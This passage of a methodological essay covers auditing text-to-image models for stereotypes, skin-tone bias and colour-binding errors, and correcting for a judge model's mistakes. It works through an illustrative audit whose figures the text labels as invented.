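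The average concentration rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes when all occupations were combined, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when it was calculated separately for each occupation and then averaged. Unrelated scenes therefore made different occupations look more alike without strengthening each one's own stereotype. Gender hardly changed. Nurses were female in 99% of the pictures from every model, and the percentage differed by at most five points between the three conditions.

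Kolli and colleagues also found no significant change across rewordings for 93.3% of occupation-label pairs. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of pictures, and a change in such a rare label is hard to detect. The gender results are more convincing, though they show a stable default, not a failure to follow instructions. As the researchers acknowledge, concentration doesn't measure harm, because a characteristic garment may be what people in that job wear.

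### Measuring skin colour

In a prompt about a person, "black" and "white" can describe race, skin, clothing or the whole picture. A model might respond to "a white doctor" by drawing a white coat. CLIP's text encoder lowercases its input, so writing "Black" instead of "black" doesn't resolve the ambiguity in models that rely on that encoder. A tester can compare "a white doctor" with "a doctor of European descent", adding "in a green coat" to both prompts so that clothing doesn't affect the comparison.

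Asking for a particular skin tone is less ambiguous, but it tests something different, because people of the same race vary widely in skin tone. *TrueSkin* (2025) used prompts that named a skin tone and varied the hair, lighting, clothing and background, with 200 pictures per tone from each of three models. It found that SDXL had trouble with dark skin and often produced darker tones when the prompt specified light skin. Other words in the prompt also affected the tone.

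Researchers often have people classify skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed, or the newer Monk Skin Tone scale. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures skin tone automatically, using CIELAB lightness and hue. In its results, most skin tones with a lightness below 40 belonged to people it separately classified as Black.

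Lightness alone is unreliable, because it depends on the lighting as well as the skin. For a surface that reflects a share Y of the light, where a perfect white has Y = 1, lightness is

L* = 116 Y^(1/3) − 16

Halving the light on a face can move its measured lightness from above 40 to below it. Skin with a lightness of 50 has a relative luminance (Y) of about 0.184. In half the light, Y drops to 0.092 and lightness to about 36. Hue changes less, as it does for a mug, except in warm light. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of gender and skin tone in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, warns that image models often add cinematic lighting, so raw red, green and blue values can be misleading.

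Skin tone matters separately from race because of colourism, the preference for lighter skin, often among people of the same race. A model could draw equal numbers of Black and white lawyers and still give the Black lawyers lighter skin than the Black cleaners, which counting people by race would miss. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tests for this more directly by comparing the skin tone of people classified as Black in pictures from Flux Schnell with the median earnings of their occupations. Such a comparison should account for lighting, since a lawyer in a bright office may measure as lighter than a cleaner in a dim corridor even if their skin is the same.

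### Hidden instructions about diversity

Commercial products that rewrite prompts can also change who appears in a picture. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, looked at how DALL-E 3 rewrote their prompts. Their request for a banana became a description of a ripe one with a "vibrant yellow color". For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "a diverse group", but for "rich people" it didn't mention diversity. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition. Even then, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity.

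This makes results from such products hard to interpret. If a model tends to draw white people but a hidden instruction adds diversity, the pictures may look balanced until a small change in wording removes the instruction. DALL-E 3's tendency to draw women in the single-person pictures studied by Wan and Chang might have come from such an instruction, and the contrast between two jobs may have brought back the stereotype. These instructions can also cause errors. In early 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

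Checking the rewritten prompt can also rule out the rewriting as the source of a bias. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The rewritten prompts did not mention race, gender or age, so those defaults must have come from the image model. Newer models that use a language model as their encoder can also take instructions from a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines how system prompts influence demographic bias. Testers using such a model should record the system prompt and keep it the same in every condition.

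### Does the cause matter to the harm?

One view is that people whom a picture misrepresents have no reason to care how the error arose. A patient who sees only white doctors and Black patients in a health leaflet gets the same message whether the model learned a stereotype or mixed up two words. On this view, intent doesn't matter either, as in NIST's account of systemic bias. Similarly, the OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the failure as an incident involving psychological and reputational harm and harm to rights, without first establishing its technical cause.

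These pictures reach the public. Michigan Public reports that the World Health Organization used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign that included a Black child in dirty clothes with the words "When you smoke, I starve". The legal scholars van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024) argue in *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* that stereotyped health images require regulation.

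A binding error can have unequal effects even if it occurs equally often for every group. Suppose a model swaps the races in 10% of its pictures, both for "a Black surgeon and a white patient" and for the reverse. If users make both requests equally often, the swaps don't change the overall share of Black surgeons on average. But a user who asked for a Black surgeon to counter a stereotype will sometimes get a picture that repeats it, while errors on the other request produce pictures that contradict it.

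The opposing view is that a developer who ignores the cause may apply the wrong remedy. Wan and Chang added a general statement that people can hold either job whatever their gender. For pictures of people with more and less power at work, the stereotype score went from 18.98 to −11.12, so the statement replaced the original stereotype with a weaker one in the opposite direction. A method that had a language model inspect the pictures and give specific feedback brought the score to 5.09.

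Corrections to a whole scene can also fail when it contains several people. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, describe how steering the whole prompt for "a group of nurses" pushes every nurse in the same direction. This can balance the totals across many pictures while making the people within each picture more alike. Their alternative finds each person's region from the model's attention and applies a separate correction there:

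corrected estimate = base + λ Σ_i M_i (steered_i − base)

M_i is the region of person i, steered_i is the model's estimate with that person's assigned gender and race, and λ sets the strength. The method made groups more varied in both FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining either model. It assigns gender and race at random unless the user specifies them, so a user who wants a historical scene would have to specify both.

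When a learned association causes the error, knowing which one helps to correct it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* tested ways to make Qwen-Image's neutral pictures less stereotyped while still matching the prompt, and combined both aims in a score from 0 to 100. Rewriting the prompt with a language model lowered the score by 0.8 points when the model wasn't given the stereotype the prompt evoked, and raised it by 8.6 points when it was. The best method that used this information raised the score by 9.5 points. When the system had to look up a likely stereotype itself, the best gain was 2.9 points.

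The two views answer different questions. A health agency can reject a stereotyped picture without knowing why the model drew it. Meta's engineers would need to know whether the white wife was missing because her description leaked onto something else in the image, because the model had learned to draw couples as the same race, or because another part of the product had changed the request.

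## From test results to a verdict

A tester may find that prompts for blue bananas often produce yellow ones and that many blue books also come out the wrong colour. It helps to weigh such results in a fixed order, because some depend on others. For instance, if the judge model misreads blue bananas, a lean towards yellow is weak evidence about the image model.

### The order of the questions

1. Is the failure real? The tester corrects the success rates for measurement error, separately for bananas and books.
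2. Does it come from the image model? The tester sends the same prompts directly to the model, bypassing the rest of the product.
3. Does it lean one way? The tester compares swapped pairs and checks whether bananas turn yellow when nothing in the prompt is yellow.
4. Does it persist where no typical colour exists? Books and mugs in the same prompts provide the answer.
5. Can the tester elicit the requested colour, with the same effort for bananas and books?
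6. Does it follow the training data? Objects that nearly always have one colour in the training pictures should revert to it most often.

| Results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| After correction, blue bananas rarely fail | The judge caused the apparent failures |
| The errors disappear when the prompt goes directly to the image model | Pipeline effect |
| Bananas and books fail about equally often beside a second object, mostly by taking its colour, but come out blue alone | Binding limit |
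| Only bananas fail, they turn yellow with no yellow in the prompt, and some method makes them blue | Learned association |
| Books also take the second object's colour, but bananas fail more often, and the extra failures are yellow | Both |
| Only bananas fail, and no method makes them blue | Undecided between a very strong association and a missing ability |
| No object comes out blue, even alone | A capability limit for that colour, not a binding limit |
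| The intervals are too wide to compare bananas with books | Undecided |

A verdict of "learned association" does not establish whether the association overrode the word "blue" or supplied a colour after the model lost that word. Checking the training data comes last because it can strengthen a verdict but rarely changes it.

A verdict of "pipeline effect" requires an ablation, a test that removes or changes one part of the system. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) did this for prompt rewriting. The rewriting step described non-Western settings in a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary, and the ablation linked those words to stereotypes in the pictures. Even an image model that follows its prompt faithfully would draw these stereotypes. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that removing the default system prompt weakened gender associations in the encoded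 text, while the encoded text stayed about as close to the original prompt as before.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let θ be the true share of pictures with the requested colour. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct pictures (its sensitivity) and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones (its specificity). The share it accepts overall is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9 for every object, true success rates of 70% and 90% are measured as 66% and 82%. This shrinks the difference from 20 points to 16, but it cannot create a difference where none exists. However, a judge can also make different mistakes on different objects, as in the table below, where it errs on 10% of the pictures of each object.

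| True success, bananas and books | The judge's mistakes | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | It rejects some blue bananas and accepts some wrongly coloured books | 70% and 90% |
| 70% and 90% | It accepts some yellow bananas and rejects some blue books | 80% and 80% |

The judge is right 90% of the time in both rows, yet it creates a 20-point difference in one and hides a 20-point difference in the other. These are extreme cases, but error rates do vary between conditions. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. The judge was wrong on 2.3% of items for one catalogue and 21.8% for another. Overall, its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled out, so they changed the measured rate by only four points.

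Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating q₁ and q₀ from a human-labelled sample and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. They also extend the method to more than two categories, which a tester needs when the judge names colours. The sample must contain enough pictures of each kind. In the catalogue study, one correction relied on only three labels of one kind and produced negative rates in three of four cases.

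Using the same correction for every condition can be worse than using none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers: q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting each model separately gave a difference of about zero, with an interval from −64 to 53 points. PPI++, which starts from people's labels and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, favoured the right model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

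Sometimes it is better for people to label the pictures without a judge. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, with the same number of human labels, a judge with q₁ = q₀ = 0.9 and unlimited pictures is more precise than people labelling alone only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. If q₁ and q₀ are both below about 0.85, the judge is never more precise. With 93 pictures per condition, people can label every picture in the main comparison.

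### An audit from complaint to verdict

All figures in this audit are invented. A user complains that a chat product is biased because it drew a yellow banana three times when asked for a blue banana beside a yellow car. The product runs an open image model and returns its rewritten prompts. A tester chooses the prompts and main comparisons in advance, then generates 1,000 pictures per prompt, using the same list of seeds for each prompt.

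When the prompts go directly to the image model, a judge model accepts 42% of the blue bananas and 63.5% of the blue books. The 21.5-point difference seems to confirm the complaint. Using separate seeds, people then label pictures until they have 100 correct and 100 wrong ones for each object. The judge accepts 80% of the correct bananas and rejects 96% of the wrong ones. For books, both figures are 95%. The corrected success rates are

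bananas: (0.42 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.76 = 50%

books: (0.635 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.90 = 65%

The corrected difference is 15 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 24. It is real but smaller than the uncorrected difference. Averaging the judge's accuracy over both objects and applying one correction would have increased the difference to 26 points.

The tester next compares the two routes. After correction, 70% of the bananas from the chat product are yellow, compared with 43% from the image model alone. Many rewritten prompts call the banana "ripe", and removing that word lowers the chat product's share to 45%. Rewriting therefore adds many yellow bananas but doesn't explain most of them.

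The remaining tests use the image model directly. These are the corrected percentages for the banana or book:

| Prompt | Blue | Yellow | Red | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana, yellow car | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Blue book, yellow car | 65 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue banana, red car | 51 | 14 | 29 | 6 |
| Blue book, red car | 66 | 1 | 29 | 4 |
| Blue banana alone | 86 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue book alone | 97 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

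The results with the red car partly overturn the first reading. Beside that car, only 14% of the bananas are yellow, while 29% are red, and books turn red just as often. About two thirds of the yellow bananas beside the yellow car therefore probably took the car's colour, as books would have. But some of the effect is specific to bananas, because 14% of them turn yellow with no yellow in the prompt, compared with 1% of books.

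The model can draw a blue banana, since 86% of those it draws alone come out blue. Stronger guidance reduces the share of yellow bananas from 11% to 3% when the banana is drawn alone, but the share of red bananas beside a red car stays at 29%. This pattern fits an association between bananas and yellow that outweighs a weak colour signal, along with a separate problem in binding colours to objects. Finally, the tester compares 20 objects and finds a correlation of 0.6 between how uniform an object's colour is in the training pictures and how often it reverts to that colour. With only 20 objects, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the objects may differ in other ways.

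The image model fails both because it associates bananas with yellow and because it has a limited ability to bind colours to the right objects, and the binding limit causes more of the failures. The product's prompt rewriting makes yellow bananas even more common. The user was right that the model leans towards yellow, but correcting that lean alone would leave most of the errors that occur when the banana is beside a yellow car.

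### Common mistakes

A test with one seed can't show how much the result would vary with another. If a model fails on half its blue bananas and half its blue books, independently, there is a one-in-four chance that a test with one picture of each will show a failure only on the banana. Such a result has no uncertainty interval and often changes when someone reruns the test with another seed.

Using only counterfactual prompts makes general weakness look like bias. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on ordinary pictures and on versions altered to contradict expectations, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. It sorted the answers into correct, biased (matching the usual case) and other. GPT-5 was right on 46.7% of the altered pictures but only 78.3% of the ordinary ones, so expectations can't account for all its errors. A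 colour test may have this problem if it reports a failure rate for blue bananas but not for yellow bananas or blue books.

A judge that shares the expectation that bananas are yellow will disagree with people mainly on blue bananas, which it will call yellow. Questions can make this worse if they first remind the judge of the usual case, as Sun and colleagues deliberately did, so a tester should avoid such reminders. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the picture helped the closed models but had weak or negative effects on several open ones, so a tester should check that showing the judge only a patch of the banana helps. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), models counted features of altered familiar things, such as the stripes on an Adidas-like logo, with only 17.05% accuracy. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points. Colour seems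 easier than counting, since the models Golovanevsky and colleagues tested named unusual colours almost as well as usual ones.

Choosing prompts after seeing the pictures exaggerates the failure rate. Suppose 20 objects each fail in 10% of pictures, and a tester makes ten pictures of each. There is a 77% chance that at least one object fails three or more times, and a report on that object alone would give a failure rate at least three times the true one. The rate will usually drop when someone generates new pictures. Testers can legitimately search for bad prompts if they claim only to find the worst cases. Plitsis and colleagues found prompts that gave up to 76% men in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that developers had adjusted for balance. Those versions had looked balanced on hand-picked prompts.

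Results from an old model may not apply to a new one. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a conclusion drawn from several studies can fail if the system, population, outcome or conditions change between one study and the next. Even a single model's score can change with the prompts. In the human ratings collected by Kamath and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev scored 73.1% on GenEval with the original prompts and 95.3% with rewritten ones. Researchers also need to recheck an automated judge against human raters for each image model. Lei and colleagues measured agreement between Gemini-3-Pro and human raters at 0.84 for pictures from Nano Banana Pro but 0.58 for pictures from FLUX.2-dev, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a report gives the version and date of the model tested, readers can easily see when its results are being applied to a different model.

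### What a report should contain

Published evaluations often omit what others need to check them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it claims to measure. A report on colour errors should include:

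- the claim, the sense of "bias" it uses, and the objects and colours it covers
- the model version, test dates, seeds, guidance and other settings, and any rewritten prompts
- every prompt, including discarded ones, and when the tester chose them
- the exact questions put to the judge and the raters, and the judge's version
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each kind of object, with intervals and the number of labels
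- the requested and drawn colour for every picture, and the pictures themselves
- every attempt at elicitation, including failures, for both the banana and the control object

Registering the protocol in advance, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends, lets readers see whether the tester later changed the prompts or comparisons. The wording of the questions can change what raters conclude about the same pictures. Wiles and colleagues asked raters about pictures from Google's Muse and Imagen in four ways. On one prompt set, one way of asking favoured Muse, one favoured Imagen and two found no significant difference.

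The report should also show that its measurements are valid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether tests of the same concept agree and whether tests of different concepts can be told apart. In a colour test, pixel measurements and human raters should agree on which bananas are blue. A score for learned association shouldn't simply track how often the model miscolours books. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim if the judge is unreliable, rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

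Totals alone don't show why pictures failed. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini make pictures with unusual spatial relations, only 38.5% passed, but the rejects included ambiguous and poor-quality pictures, so the pass rate doesn't show how often Gemini fell back on the usual arrangement. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for individual test items so that others can assess validity. With the pictures and their seeds, another researcher could relabel the bananas, try a newer judge, or check whether the yellow ones came mainly from prompts with a yellow car.
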